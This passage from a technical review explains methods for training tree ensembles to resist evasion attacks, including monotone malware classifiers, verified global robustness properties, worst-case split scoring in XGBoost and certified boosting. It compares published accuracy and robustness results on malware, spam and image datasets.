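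The researchers did not attack either model. Attacking the monotone model was unnecessary within their threat model, because the proof guarantees its 61.9% detection rate against every change they consider easy to make. For the ordinary model, they cite earlier work in which changing five features on average was enough to evade a detector.

Incer and colleagues interpret the 13-point loss as the tradeoff for security. The loss reflects both the monotonicity constraint and the use of only half the features. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) attributes the 62% detection rate to the strictness of monotonicity, but the experiment cannot show this because it did not include an ordinary model trained on the reduced features.

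Incer and colleagues also found that they could avoid much of the loss by combining the two models and flagging a file if either one did. They set the monotone model's false positive rate to about 0.5% to keep the overall rate near 1%. Without attacks, the pair detected 75% of the malware on average over the five dates, as much as the ordinary model alone. The monotone model in the pair detected 56% on its own, and padding cannot hide those files. The combination gives up about six points of guaranteed detection compared with using only the monotone model.

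### Attacks that remain, and Microsoft's deployment

An attacker can still remove or disguise the features that give the malware away, for example by rewriting it to get the same result through different functions. Incer and colleagues expect this to be possible but not trivial, and aim only to make evasion harder. The guarantee also doesn't cover the 38% of malware that the model missed even without evasion.

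Some changes that look like additions may also remove features. Packing a file raises the packer feature, but it also hides the file's contents, which could hide imports. Incer and colleagues reduce this risk by running each program in a sandbox and merging the imports seen there with those listed in the file. Some imports could still be missed if the sandbox run doesn't reveal them.

In a 2019 blog post, Microsoft reported that it had adopted monotone models in Defender's antivirus. The first, deployed in late 2018, were logistic regressions rather than trees. A logistic regression adds up weighted features and is monotone if no weight is negative. By the time of the post, Microsoft had three monotone classifiers running alongside the ordinary ones, with another model combining all the outputs.

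The company says the monotone models detect less malware overall but catch some that the other models miss because of harmless features. It also says that one monotone model protects an average of 200,000 devices a month from malware that no other model stops. The post gives neither a false positive rate nor the share of that malware that was padded with harmless features, so the figure does not measure resistance to evasion.

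Microsoft also describes malware families whose developers obtained trusted certificates by impersonating legitimate businesses. This weakens the assumption that attackers cannot get a trusted signature. Incer and colleagues accepted only signers with at least 100 benign programs and no malicious ones in the training data, and checked the list by hand. A certificate in the name of an unknown firm would therefore not help an attacker against their model, but one stolen from a listed company would.

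### Other properties that hold for every input

Monotonicity is of no use for features that an attacker can move both ways, and dropping such features can cost a lot of accuracy. Yizheng Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, looked for guarantees that would let a model keep them. They call a feature low-cost if an attacker can change it at will with trivial effort, and train models to have one or more of these properties:

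- *Monotonicity:* raising a chosen feature never lowers the score (or never raises it).
- *Stability:* changing a chosen feature to any other value shifts the score by at most a constant c.
- *High confidence:* if the model gives an input a probability of at least 0.98 of being malicious, changing low-cost features cannot make it pass as benign.
- *Redundancy:* the same holds when the attacker changes several low-cost features, unless the changes touch every one of several groups of features.
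- *Small neighbourhood:* if no feature moves by more than ε standard deviations, the score shifts by at most c·ε.

Each property is global, meaning it must hold for all possible inputs. Yizheng Chen and colleagues wanted this because malware and spam change over time, so a property checked on current test data may fail on later inputs.

Their model is a set of rules that starts as a boosted ensemble. Each leaf becomes a rule that adds the leaf's value to the score if an input passes all the tests on the path to that leaf. Training then alternates between improving accuracy and repairing violations.

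1. *Add a tree.* XGBoost fits the next tree, and its leaves join the set of rules.
2. *Search for a violation.* An integer program looks for two inputs, x and x′, that break a property. The evasion program of Kantchelian and colleagues starts from one given input, but here both inputs are free. If the solver proves that no such pair exists, training returns to step 1.
3. *Repair the rules.* The pair becomes a constraint on the rules' values, which stays in force for the rest of training. The algorithm makes one pass of gradient descent under all the constraints so far, using smooth approximations of the rules' yes-or-no tests, and returns to step 2.

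The paper illustrates this with a detector for cryptojacking, in which a website secretly uses visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency. The detector's score must not fall as a site runs more web workers (background threads). One rule gives a score of 1.39 to sites that use WebAssembly, a format for fast code, and have at most one worker. Another gives 1.25 to sites with two or three workers. The solver finds that a WebAssembly site can lower its score from 1.39 to 1.25 by going from one worker to three. The repair requires the first score to be no higher than the second, and retraining sets both to 1.32.

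The procedure can fail if the constraints become impossible to satisfy together, but any model it returns has the required properties. The researchers also trained neural networks on attacks against the same properties, but these networks mostly failed to acquire them.

Yizheng Chen and colleagues used three datasets: 4,000 websites, half of them cryptojacking; 40,000 Twitter accounts; and about 423,000 links posted on Twitter. They chose the constraints partly by how much changes would cost an attacker. For instance, prices in 6,125 advertisements for Twitter accounts rose with the number of followers, so they required the spam score never to rise with that number. A spammer who wants to lower the score by changing the follower count then has to pay for more followers.

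The table gives the share of malicious test inputs detected, followed by the false positive rate, both in percent.

| Model | Cryptojacking | Spam accounts | Spam links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary XGBoost | 100 / 0.3 | 87.0 / 2.3 | 99.0 / 1.5 |
| Monotone XGBoost | 99.8 / 0.3 | 86.7 / 2.7 | 99.4 / 1.7 |
| Rules: monotonicity | 100 / 0.3 | 83.2 / 3.2 | 96.3 / 3.5 |
| Rules: stability | 100 / 0.3 | 86.0 / 2.1 | 92.9 / 3.3 |
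| Rules: high confidence | 100 / 0.3 | 86.1 / 2.6 | 97.6 / 5.4 |
| Rules: redundancy | – | 85.5 / 3.2 | – |
| Rules: small neighbourhood | 100 / 0.3 | 83.9 / 2.5 | 97.1 / 2.8 |
| Rules: all of the above that apply | 100 / 3.2 | 81.6 / 2.4 | – |

On spam accounts, requiring all five properties lowers detection by 5.4 points. On cryptojacking, requiring all four that apply does not lower detection but raises false positives about tenfold. The results include no model with all the properties for spam links, the largest dataset. For users who need only monotonicity, XGBoost's built-in constraint does better on both Twitter datasets.

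The high-confidence property is the strongest argument for the method. The high-confidence model detected 97.6% of spam links, compared with 79.9% for an ensemble of the same size that did not use the low-cost features. But the guarantee covers only detections with a probability of at least 0.98, and on the Twitter data it holds only if the attacker changes no more than one low-cost feature.

Some of the other guarantees are weak as configured. The stability constant for the Twitter data is 8, so changing one "stable" feature could shift the score by up to 8. Under the usual conversion from scores to probabilities, that is enough to turn an account from 98% likely to be spam (a score of about 3.9) into 98% likely to be legitimate (about −3.9). The small-neighbourhood property allows shifts of 5 for accounts and 15 for links. For cryptojacking, both limits are much tighter, at 0.1.

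Training is also slow. The median time was 25 minutes for cryptojacking, 29 hours for spam accounts and three days for spam links, while ordinary XGBoost took about a minute. These ensembles had at most ten trees, compared with 1,000 in the malware models of Incer and colleagues. Since the solver has to run again after every repair, much larger ensembles may take too long to train.

### The constraint and the features

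The Twitter results suggest that a monotone constraint reduces performance only slightly, but later work on malware suggests otherwise. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, define a detector as robust if no sequence of the attacker's program transformations can change its classification from malicious to benign. They prove that a detector is robust if the transformations never lower any feature and the model is monotone in all features. This generalizes the guarantee of Incer and colleagues, and likewise holds for any number of changes.

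The first condition rules out many standard features. EMBER, a widely used set of several thousand features for Windows programs, includes the share of a program's bytes that have each value. An attacker who cannot remove any bytes can still lower one value's share by adding bytes with other values. Gimenez and colleagues therefore chose 40 features by hand, such as the number of sections in a file and the number of imported functions. They judged that an attacker without the malware's source code would find these hard to reduce. This assumes a weaker attacker than one who can rewrite the program.

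They trained models on 12,000 malicious and 12,000 benign files and tested them on malware from families not seen in training. They also ran eight attacks on 200 detected malware samples, with a limit of 60 seconds per attack. The table shows their results for boosted trees. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a random malicious file a higher score than a random benign one, so random guessing would give an AUC of 50%.

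| Features | Model | AUC | Samples no attack could hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER | Ordinary | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| EMBER | Monotone | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| 40 chosen by hand | Ordinary | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| 40 chosen by hand | Monotone | 76.2% | 100% |
| EMBER, selected from attacks | Ordinary | 93.8% | 100% |
| EMBER, selected from attacks | Monotone | 86.7% | 100% |

The last two rows use only those EMBER features that never fell in a collection of 1,033 attack examples.

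On the full EMBER set, the constraint did not help, because attackers can lower many of the features. With better features, even the ordinary models resisted almost every attack, so nearly all of the robustness in these tests came from the features. The constraint adds protection against stronger attacks that the experiment did not include. But only the monotone model on the hand-chosen features comes with a proof, and it has by far the lowest AUC. A new attack could lower one of the automatically selected features even if no recorded attack had changed it.

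Gimenez and colleagues consider a random forest on the hand-chosen features the best compromise. It had an AUC of 94.6% and resisted the attacks on 98.5% of the samples, but its robustness is not guaranteed. Adversarial training on the full EMBER set kept the AUC at 97.6% for both random forests and ordinary boosted trees, with a resistance of about 95%.

Unlike the 2018 experiment, this one measures the effect of the constraint separately from the effect of dropping features. With the 40 hand-chosen features, the constraint alone lowers AUC by 16 points. It barely reduced performance on the Twitter data, but there it applied to only six of 15 features for accounts and seven of 25 for links. The number of constrained features can't fully explain the difference, since all seven cryptojacking features were constrained with almost no loss in performance.

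It probably matters more whether the required direction matches the data. Using more web workers is a sign of cryptojacking, but ordinary software may well import more functions than malware does, and a monotone model cannot use a large number of imports as evidence that a file is harmless.

Transforming the features first might recover some of the lost accuracy. Gimenez and colleagues prove that any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone model on suitably transformed features. But their proof builds the transformation from the scores of a detector that is already robust, so it is little help in finding such a transformation.

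Their practical version, ERDALT, learns the transformation from attack examples. For instance, if attackers swap one Windows function for an equivalent one, ERDALT can learn to count the two together, so that the swap changes nothing. ERDALT is a neural network, not a tree model. On EMBER, it reached an AUC of 93.0% and resisted the attacks on 96.0% of the samples. However, its guarantee holds only if the training examples cover every change attackers can make to the features.

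## Scoring splits by their worst case, 2019

Monotone constraints protect only against changes in one direction, and adversarial boosting does little to protect the first trees of an ensemble. Chen and colleagues addressed both problems in 2019 by changing how a tree chooses its splits. Their method assumes that an attacker can raise or lower every feature by up to ε, and it scores each candidate split under the most damaging of these changes. It does this at every node, starting with the root of the first tree.

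### The best split after the worst attack

Ordinary training compares all features j and thresholds η and picks the pair with the highest score S, for example the highest information gain. Robust training picks the pair with the highest robust score:

RS(j, η) = min S(j, η, I′)

Here I is the set of training points at the node, and I′ is any version of that set in which each feature of each point has moved by at most ε. This is a max-min problem because the training algorithm chooses the split to maximise the score, while the attacker chooses I′ to minimise it.

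The attacker can push a point across the threshold η only if its value of feature j lies between η − ε and η + ε. These points form the split's ambiguity set, and the attacker chooses which side each of them ends up on.

Suppose a node holds 10 spam messages and 10 ordinary ones, and training has to choose between two splits.

- *Split 1* sends 9 spam and 1 ordinary message to the left, and 1 spam and 9 ordinary messages to the right. Each side has a Gini impurity of 1 − 0.9² − 0.1² = 0.18, so the weighted average is also 0.18. However, three of the spam messages on the left and three of the ordinary messages on the right lie within ε of the threshold.
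- *Split 2* sends 7 spam and 3 ordinary messages to the left, and 3 spam and 7 ordinary messages to the right. Its weighted impurity is 0.42, and no message lies within ε of the threshold.

Ordinary training picks Split 1 because its impurity, 0.18, is lower. But an attacker who moves all six messages across leaves 6 spam and 4 ordinary messages on the left, and 4 spam and 6 ordinary messages on the right. This raises the impurity to 0.48, close to the undivided node's 0.5. Split 2 stays at 0.42, so robust training picks it instead. If each side predicts its majority class, Split 1 classifies 18 of the 20 messages correctly without an attack and 12 under attack. Split 2 classifies 14 correctly in both cases.

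In this example the attacker has 2⁶ = 64 ways to distribute the six movable messages. The Gini impurity depends only on how many messages of each class are on each side, so there are only 16 outcomes to check. Other scores do not allow this shortcut. In boosting, each training point has its own derivatives of the loss, so it matters which spam messages cross as well as how many. An ambiguity set of 40 points then has more than a trillion arrangements.

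Chen and colleagues write the general problem as an NP-hard integer program with one yes-or-no variable for each point in the ambiguity set. Training would also require solving it for every candidate split, and a node with 10,000 points and 50 features can have about 500,000 of them. The method therefore relies on one approximation for trees that use information gain and another for XGBoost.

### Making the two class fractions equal

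A theorem in the paper shows which way an attacker can move points to lower the information gain of a two-class split. Let N₀ and N₁ be the numbers of ordinary and spam messages at the node, and n₀ and n₁ the numbers of each on the left. If n₀/N₀ is smaller than n₁/N₁, moving an ordinary message from right to left lowers the information gain, as long as the move does not take n₀/N₀ past n₁/N₁. The same holds with the classes exchanged.

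The attacker should therefore bring the two fractions as close together as possible. When they are equal, both sides contain the same mix of classes as the whole node, so the split gives no information about the class.

The algorithm starts from the messages that are certain to be on the left. For each possible number of movable ordinary messages on the left, it calculates how many movable spam messages would make the fractions equal. It rounds that number up and down, keeps it within the number available, and records the combination with the smallest gap.

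In Split 1, 6 spam messages and 1 ordinary message are certain to be on the left. If the attacker puts all 3 movable ordinary messages there too, n₀/N₀ becomes 4/10. Matching that fraction would take only 4 spam messages on the left, but 6 are already fixed there, so the algorithm adds none. The gap is 6/10 − 4/10 = 0.2. Any other combination has a larger gap, so the algorithm finds the worst case from the example.

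This approximation is close to exact. If the attacker cannot make the fractions meet, the theorem implies that the worst case is to move them as close together as possible. Otherwise, the fractions may still not become exactly equal, because the attacker can only move whole points, and the combination with the smallest gap may then have a gain slightly above the lowest. Chen and colleagues prove a matching theorem for the Gini impurity, so the same procedure works for both scores.

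Scoring splits this way is slow because the work at each threshold grows with the size of the ambiguity set, which can include most of the points in the node. For n points and d features, finding one split can take time proportional to d·n², while ordinary training needs about d·n·log n. Vos and Verwer later avoided this extra work with a formula that gives the worst-case Gini impurity in constant time.

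### Four cases for XGBoost

XGBoost's split score depends on the sum of the loss's first derivatives and the sum of its second derivatives on each side of the split. When a point crosses the threshold, its derivatives move from one side's sums to the other's.

Finding the most harmful set of crossings would take too long, so the robust version of XGBoost calculates the score for only four cases:

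1. No point moves.
2. Every point in the ambiguity set goes to the left.
3. Every point in the ambiguity set goes to the right.
4. The points in the ambiguity set swap sides.

The robust score is the lowest of the four scores. XGBoost can keep running sums as it moves through the sorted values, so scoring the four cases takes constant time per threshold. Nothing else in the program changes, and Gerlach and colleagues report no increase in complexity over ordinary XGBoost.

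Four cases are not always enough, as the same 20 messages can show. In the first round of boosting, the model gives every message a 50% probability of being spam. With the usual logistic loss, the first derivative is −0.5 for spam and 0.5 for ordinary messages, and the second derivative is 0.25 for both. For simplicity, the score's two penalties, λ and γ, are both 0 here.

A third candidate, Split 3, sends 8 spam and 2 ordinary messages to the left, and 2 spam and 8 ordinary messages to the right. On each side, 2 spam and 2 ordinary messages lie within ε of the threshold. The table shows each split's score, where higher is better.

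| | No move | All left | All right | Swap | True worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split 1 | 6.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Split 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Split 3 | 3.6 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 3.6 | 0.4 |

The four cases reveal the weakness of Split 1 but not that of Split 3. In Split 3, swapping exchanges two spam and two ordinary messages on each side for the same numbers from the other, so the score stays the same. Sending all eight to one side improves it. The most harmful attack moves only the two spam messages from left to right and the two ordinary messages from right to left, which leaves 6 spam and 4 ordinary messages on the left and 4 spam and 6 ordinary on the right. Robust XGBoost misses this attack, gives Split 3 a score of 3.6 and ranks it above Split 2, although Split 2 is much better in the worst case.

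In *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019), Yizheng Chen, Wang and colleagues go through the ambiguity set one point at a time and put each point on the side where it does more harm. This procedure finds the true worst case on Split 3. In their tests on real data, it found a more harmful arrangement than the four cases did 93% of the time on average. Over four datasets, the boosted models they trained with it needed changes 1.25 times as large to evade as models trained with the four cases, with the same number and depth of trees.

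The attacker can choose any of the four cases, so the lowest of their scores is either equal to the true worst case or above it. This makes it an optimistic estimate, which cannot serve as a certificate. Andriushchenko and Hein (2019) make the same criticism in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, noting that the approximation comes "without any guarantees".

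Even an exact score would not provide a certificate, because it would describe only the training points at a single node, not the finished ensemble's response to a new input. Calzavara and colleagues also object that the attacks assumed at different nodes can be inconsistent with each other. Users of the method have to measure the finished model's robustness separately.

### Distortion gained and accuracy lost

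Chen and colleagues trained ordinary and robust XGBoost models on eleven datasets with features scaled from 0 to 1. They measured robustness with a general-purpose attack on all eleven and with an exact mixed-integer linear program (MILP) on the five where it was feasible. Their later verification paper reports exact results for robust models on several of the larger datasets.

The table covers nine datasets. Each cell gives the ordinary model's value, then the robust model's. The exact figures come from the verification paper, except those for cod-rna, a biological dataset with eight features. Covtype is a dataset of forest cover types.

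| Dataset | Training ε | Clean accuracy | Mean distortion, attack | Mean minimum distortion, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.3 | 98.0% → 98.0% | 0.072 → 0.373 | 0.011 → 0.264 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 90.3% → 90.3% | 0.049 → 0.156 | 0.014 → 0.091 |
| Web spam | 0.05 | 99.2% → 98.3% | 0.024 → 0.049 | 0.00076 → 0.015 |
| ijcnn1 | 0.1 | 98.0% → 95.9% | 0.047 → 0.054 | 0.030 → 0.036 |
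| Covtype | 0.2 | 87.7% → 84.7% | 0.061 → 0.081 | 0.028 → 0.046 |
| HIGGS | 0.05 | 76.0% → 70.9% | 0.014 → 0.022 | 0.0028 → 0.0084 |
| cod-rna | 0.2 | 96.5% → 88.0% | 0.053 → 0.062 | 0.034 → 0.054 |
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 96.4% → 97.8% | 0.215 → 0.411 | 0.210 → 0.400 |
| Diabetes | 0.2 | 77.3% → 78.6% | 0.060 → 0.139 | 0.049 → 0.112 |

The method does best on MNIST. Both models classify 98.0% of the test images correctly, and the attack needs changes 5.18 times as large to fool the robust one. Measured by the exact program, the improvement is about 24-fold, though on only 50 images. On web spam, the improvement is twofold when measured by the attack and about twentyfold by the exact program. In both cases the attack greatly overestimated the distortion needed to fool the ordinary model and was closer on the robust one, so it understated the benefit of robust training.

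On other datasets, the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is much worse. On cod-rna, the error rate rises from 3.5% to 12.0%, while the exact distortion grows by a factor of only 1.6. On HIGGS, accuracy falls by about five percentage points and the exact distortion triples, but changing each feature by less than 1% of its range is still enough, on average, to fool the robust model.

The data probably explains much of this difference. Andriushchenko and Hein note that more than 80% of the pixels in MNIST are 0 or 1. A threshold near 0.5 is far from both values, so a tree can avoid fragile thresholds without giving up useful splits. Features with evenly spread values have no such gap.

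Part of the loss on cod-rna may also come from training against an attacker too strong for the data. At ε = 0.2, the ambiguity set of a split can cover 40% of the feature's range. In their tests, Andriushchenko and Hein reduced ε to 0.025 for cod-rna and 0.05 for diabetes so that robust models could be about as accurate as ordinary ones.

Adding trees recovers some accuracy but reduces robustness. On cod-rna, the robustly trained ensemble's accuracy was 81.0% with 20 trees, 88.0% with 80 and 92.5% with 200, while the mean distortion found by the attack fell from 0.077 to 0.062 and then to 0.058. On covtype, going from 20 to 200 trees raised accuracy from 77.5% to 89.4% and lowered the distortion from 0.125 to 0.073. Results for a single ensemble size therefore show only one of the possible trade-offs between accuracy and robustness.

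Andriushchenko and Hein also calculated the adversarial accuracy of the robust image models that Chen and colleagues had published. The MNIST model reached 68.8% at ε = 0.3. The Fashion-MNIST model reached only 34.9% at ε = 0.1, with a clean accuracy of 85.6% instead of the 90.3% in the original paper. Both tests used the same ε as the training, so training at a given ε does not make a model robust at that ε on every input.

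The improvement extends to other distances. On the task of telling handwritten 2s from 6s, the exact mean distortion rose from 0.72 to 1.84 under L1 and from 0.18 to 0.78 under L2. Adversarial boosting had made the model easier to evade under both distances. On cod-rna, the improvement was only 10% under L1 and 32% under L2.

### Small gains in accuracy, and deeper trees

Robust training raised clean accuracy on the breast-cancer and diabetes datasets. It also raised clean accuracy for two of the three single trees that Chen and colleagues trained with information gain, from 92.9% to 98.6% on ionosphere, a small set of radar measurements, and from 94.2% to 94.8% on breast cancer.

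They suggest two reasons. A robust score favours thresholds with few points nearby, which should also make the tree less sensitive to random noise in the training data. The robust score is also never higher than the ordinary one, so the algorithm splits more cautiously, which can prevent overfitting. On artificial data with two features, the robust trees drew simpler boundaries between the classes.

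Both explanations are plausible, but the gains are too small to test them. The test sets contain 137 breast-cancer cases, 154 diabetes cases and 70 ionosphere cases. The boosted models classified two more cases correctly on breast cancer and two more on diabetes. The single trees classified one more correctly on breast cancer and four more on ionosphere.

Whether robust training raises or lowers accuracy also varies with the type of model. On the diabetes dataset, it raised the accuracy of the boosted trees by 1.3 percentage points but lowered that of a random forest by 0.7 and that of a single tree by 5.9. Robustness increased far more consistently. The exact mean distortion rose from 0.072 to 0.154 for the same forest and from 0.060 to 0.203 for the single tree.

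Robust training may work partly by keeping trees simple, so Chen and colleagues tested on MNIST whether making ordinary trees shallower would have the same benefit. The ordinary models remained much easier to fool than the robust ones at every depth and number of trees they tried, and small ensembles of shallow trees also lost a lot of accuracy.

Robust models sometimes needed deeper trees than ordinary ones to reach similar accuracy. The maximum depth rose from 6 to 8 for breast cancer, from 4 to 5 for cod-rna and from 4 to 6 for the 2s and 6s. Chen and colleagues compare this to neural networks, which also need more capacity when trained against attacks. Trees probably need the extra depth because robust training avoids many of the splits that separate the classes best, as it did with Split 1, and it takes more of the weaker splits to separate them as well.

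The extra depth makes the model larger and can make it slower to check. For the 2s and 6s, the exact program averaged 23 seconds per image on the ordinary model and 92 seconds on the robust one. Something besides depth also contributes, because on Fashion-MNIST the time rose from 19 to 41 minutes even though both models had the same maximum depth.

### Using the method

Chen and colleagues published their version of XGBoost, in which users can turn on robust training with two settings, one for the training method and one for ε. The method allows a separate ε for each feature, but according to the documentation, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *robusttrees*, the code applies the same ε to all of them. Users therefore need to put the features on a common scale and cannot specify that some are harder to change than others.

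The code also assumes that no values are missing, since it is unclear what a change of size ε to a missing value would mean. This can cause trouble with sparse data, such as word counts in emails, because file formats often leave out zeros and XGBoost treats the omitted entries as missing. The documentation advises users to write the zeros into the file.

The approach has remained more competitive in random forests than in boosting. In their 2025 comparison, Gerlach and colleagues tested both the robust version of XGBoost and random forests built with the constant-time heuristic of Chen and colleagues. Those forests and the forests of Vos and Verwer clearly achieved the best clean and adversarial accuracy for their training time.

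## Boosting with a bound on the worst-case loss, 2019 to 2022

Robust XGBoost scores each split with an optimistic estimate of the attack, so its scores do not guarantee the finished model's robustness. In 2019, Andriushchenko and Hein developed a boosting method in which each new tree must lower the whole ensemble's robust loss, or an upper bound on that loss. The same calculation also certifies the model's predictions on new inputs, and it is exact for ensembles of decision stumps.

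### The exact worst case for stumps

Suppose an ensemble of T stumps gives an input x the score F(x), and the label y is +1 or −1. A point withstands every L∞ attack with budget ε if its margin, y·F(x), stays positive even in the worst case:

G(x, y) = min y·F(x + δ), over all δ with |δₖ| ≤ ε for every feature k

Each stump tests a single feature. Adding up the stumps that test the same feature turns the score into a sum with one part per feature, F(x) = F₁(x₁) + … + F_d(x_d). Under an L∞ budget, the attacker can move each feature by up to ε whatever happens to the others, so the minimum of the sum equals the sum of the minima:

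G(x, y) = Σₖ min y·Fₖ(xₖ + δₖ)

Each minimum now involves only one number. Fₖ changes only at the thresholds on feature k, so the algorithm needs to check only one value in each interval the attacker can reach. Sorting the thresholds takes O(T log T) time and running sums give the total in every interval, so the whole check also takes O(T log T).

For example, take the input x = (0.5, 0.5) with label +1, a budget of ε = 0.1 and these three stumps:

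| Stump | Feature | Threshold | Value below | Value at or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.45 | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| B | 1 | 0.55 | +0.5 | −0.2 |
| C | 2 | 0.7 | +0.3 | −0.3 |

Without an attack, the score is 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.4. The attacker can move feature 1 anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. Stumps A and B add up to −0.1 below 0.45, 1.1 between the two thresholds, and 0.4 at 0.55 and above, so their worst total is −0.1. Feature 2 can rise only to 0.6, which leaves stump C at 0.3. The worst score is therefore −0.1 + 0.3 = 0.2, so the point is robust.

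A cruder check adds each stump's worst value and gets −0.6 − 0.2 + 0.3 = −0.5, which proves nothing. No input can produce both negative values, because stump A gives −0.6 only if feature 1 is below 0.45 and stump B gives −0.2 only if feature 1 is at least 0.55.

### Choosing the next stump

Andriushchenko and Hein use the exponential loss, exp(−margin). It falls as the margin rises, so the robust loss on a point is exp(−G). In the example, the robust loss is exp(−0.2) ≈ 0.82, compared with a loss of 0.25 without an attack.

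A new stump consists of a feature j, a threshold b, a left value u and a right value v. For each training point, the algorithm computes three numbers from the existing stumps: the worst margin R from all features other than j, the worst margin h_L from feature j if the attacker ends up left of b, and the worst margin h_R if the attacker ends up on the right. With the new stump, the point's worst margin is

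R + min(h_L + y·u, h_R + y·v)

If the attacker can reach only one side of b, only that side's term counts.

Suppose the candidate in the example tests feature 1 at 0.5, with values +0.2 on the left and −0.3 on the right. Here R = 0.3, h_L = −0.1 and h_R = 0.4, so the worst margin rises from 0.2 to 0.3 + min(0.1, 0.1) = 0.4. It rises even though the new stump's right value counts against the correct label, because the existing stumps give a lower margin on the left and a large enough margin on the right to offset the −0.3.

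For a given feature and threshold, each point's worst margin is the smaller of two linear functions of u and v. This makes the total robust loss convex in u and v, so any local minimum is global. The algorithm finds this minimum by adjusting u and v in turn. It tries thresholds just beyond the attacker's reach from each training point, at xᵢⱼ − ε and xᵢⱼ + ε plus or minus a tiny amount, so n points give at most 2n candidates per feature. If neighbouring thresholds give the same loss, it picks the middle of the tied range. After searching every feature, it keeps the stump with the lowest total loss. The search takes O(n² T log T) time per feature.

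Here, the stump's values are fixed first and the attacker responds to them, as in a real evasion, whereas in the robust scores of Chen and colleagues the attacker moves the training points first and the leaf values then adapt to the moved points.

### A looser sum for trees

A deeper tree can test several features, so the score no longer separates by feature, and exact checking becomes NP-complete. For trees, Andriushchenko and Hein therefore use the cruder sum from the example, the simple lower bound that adds up the worst reachable leaf in each tree f_t:

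G̃(x, y) = Σₜ min y·fₜ(x + δ)

Computing G̃ takes one pass through the leaves of each tree. Whatever input the attacker chooses, each tree contributes at least its own minimum, so the total is at least G̃. No allowed change can therefore flip the prediction if G̃ is positive, but such a change may or may not exist if G̃ is zero or less.

For the same reason, exp(−G̃) is an upper bound on the robust loss, and training minimises this bound. The bound is at least 1 for every training point without a certificate, so its average over the training set can't be lower than the share of uncertified points. Training can bring the average close to zero only by certifying nearly all the training points.

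The algorithm grows each tree greedily, one split at a time. It stores G̃ for the earlier trees and sends each training point to every node the attacker could move it to. A point within ε of a threshold therefore goes to both sides, and the loss counts whichever side is worse. A split that lowers the loss in its own branch can still raise the total loss, because some of its points can also reach other branches. The algorithm therefore prunes the finished tree from the leaves upwards, which guarantees that each new tree lowers the bound on the training loss. In the worst case, training time grows with n², compared with n log n for XGBoost.

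The bound is much tighter on models trained this way than on ordinary ones. On the diabetes dataset, an attacker could defeat an ordinary ensemble of depth-8 trees on 83.1% of the test points, while the bound was 91.6%. For robust trees of depth 4, the bound was within half a percentage point of the exact figure on all eight two-class datasets tested.

The thresholds probably explain this. On the task of telling handwritten 2s from 6s, almost all of the robust model's thresholds lie between 0.3 and 0.7. At ε = 0.3, an attacker can't push a fully black or white pixel across them. In many trees, the worst reachable leaf must therefore be the one the unaltered image already reaches, so adding up the worst leaves gives a bound close to the true worst case.

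For stumps, the researchers could compare training on the exact loss with training on the bound. Neither gave consistently lower errors under attack, and training on the bound took about a quarter of the time.

### Errors with and without an attack

Andriushchenko and Hein report robust test error, which is 100% minus adversarial accuracy. The table lists clean error, then robust error, in percent, for boosted trees of depth 4. Adversarial training here adds altered points in every round, much as in adversarial boosting but under L∞. The four-case scores are those of Chen and colleagues.

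| Dataset | ε | Ordinary | Adversarial training | Four-case scores | Loss bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 0.7 / 81.0 | 0.0 / 27.0 | 0.7 / 13.1 | 0.7 / 6.6 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 22.7 / 55.2 | 26.6 / 46.8 | 22.1 / 40.3 | 27.3 / 35.7 |
| cod-rna | 0.025 | 3.4 / 41.6 | 10.9 / 24.8 | 10.2 / 24.2 | 6.9 / 21.3 |
| Digits 2 vs. 6 | 0.3 | 0.4 / 89.6 | 2.3 / 15.1 | 0.5 / 6.9 | 0.7 / 3.8 |
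| Sandals vs. sneakers | 0.1 | 1.7 / 99.8 | 5.5 / 14.1 | 3.1 / 13.2 | 3.6 / 8.0 |
| Speed signs 30 vs. 70 | 8/255 | 14.2 / 31.4 | 16.2 / 26.7 | 11.5 / 28.8 | 13.8 / 20.9 |

(For the ordinary cod-rna model, the paper's main table has 37.6%, but its detailed results give that as the attack's figure and 41.6% as the exact one.)

The loss bound gives the lowest robust error on all six datasets and on the two others the researchers tested. The best evidence on tabular data comes from cod-rna, which has more than 270,000 test points. On that dataset, the new method has lower clean and robust error than the four-case scores, but its clean error is still twice the ordinary model's.

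The other two tabular datasets are tiny. On diabetes, the attacker defeats seven fewer of the 154 test cases than with the four-case scores, but the model makes eight more mistakes without any attack. The diabetes data may also be too simple to be a good test of ensembles. When the researchers trained stumps on the exact loss and used validation data to choose how many to use, they got a single stump. It had the same clean error as the robust trees, 27.3%, and a lower robust error, 31.8%.

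The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bound. The two robust methods used different loss functions, and the new method also capped all leaf values, which its developers found helpful on its own.

Adversarial training did worse than training with the loss bound on all eight datasets. Andriushchenko and Hein suggest adversarial training may not suit models built in stages, which is consistent with the failure of adversarial boosting under L∞. They also argue that it makes no sense to train against an attack when a tight upper bound on the robust loss is available, because an attack gives only a lower bound.

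For image datasets with ten classes, they trained one ensemble per class and compared the scores. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the robust error was 12.5% and the clean error 2.7%. On Fashion-MNIST at ε = 0.1, the robust error was 23.2% and the clean error 14.2%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the robust error was 74.7% at ε = 8/255 and the clean error 58.5%, so the model misclassified most photographs even without an attack.

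The MNIST and Fashion-MNIST results come from the exact mixed-integer linear program (MILP), which ran for 5.5 and 3.3 days respectively. Users who can't wait that long can use the fast bound, which took under five seconds on each full test set and guaranteed errors of at most 15.8% and 25.9%.

Under attack, the new MNIST and Fashion-MNIST models make less than half as many errors as the robust models published by Chen and colleagues. Some of that gap may come from tree depth, which was 8 in Chen's models and up to 30 in the new ones. The new trees also had a lower robust error on Fashion-MNIST than the best certified neural network in the comparison, which had 30.7%. The best networks did better than the trees on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with robust errors of 8.1% and 68.0%.

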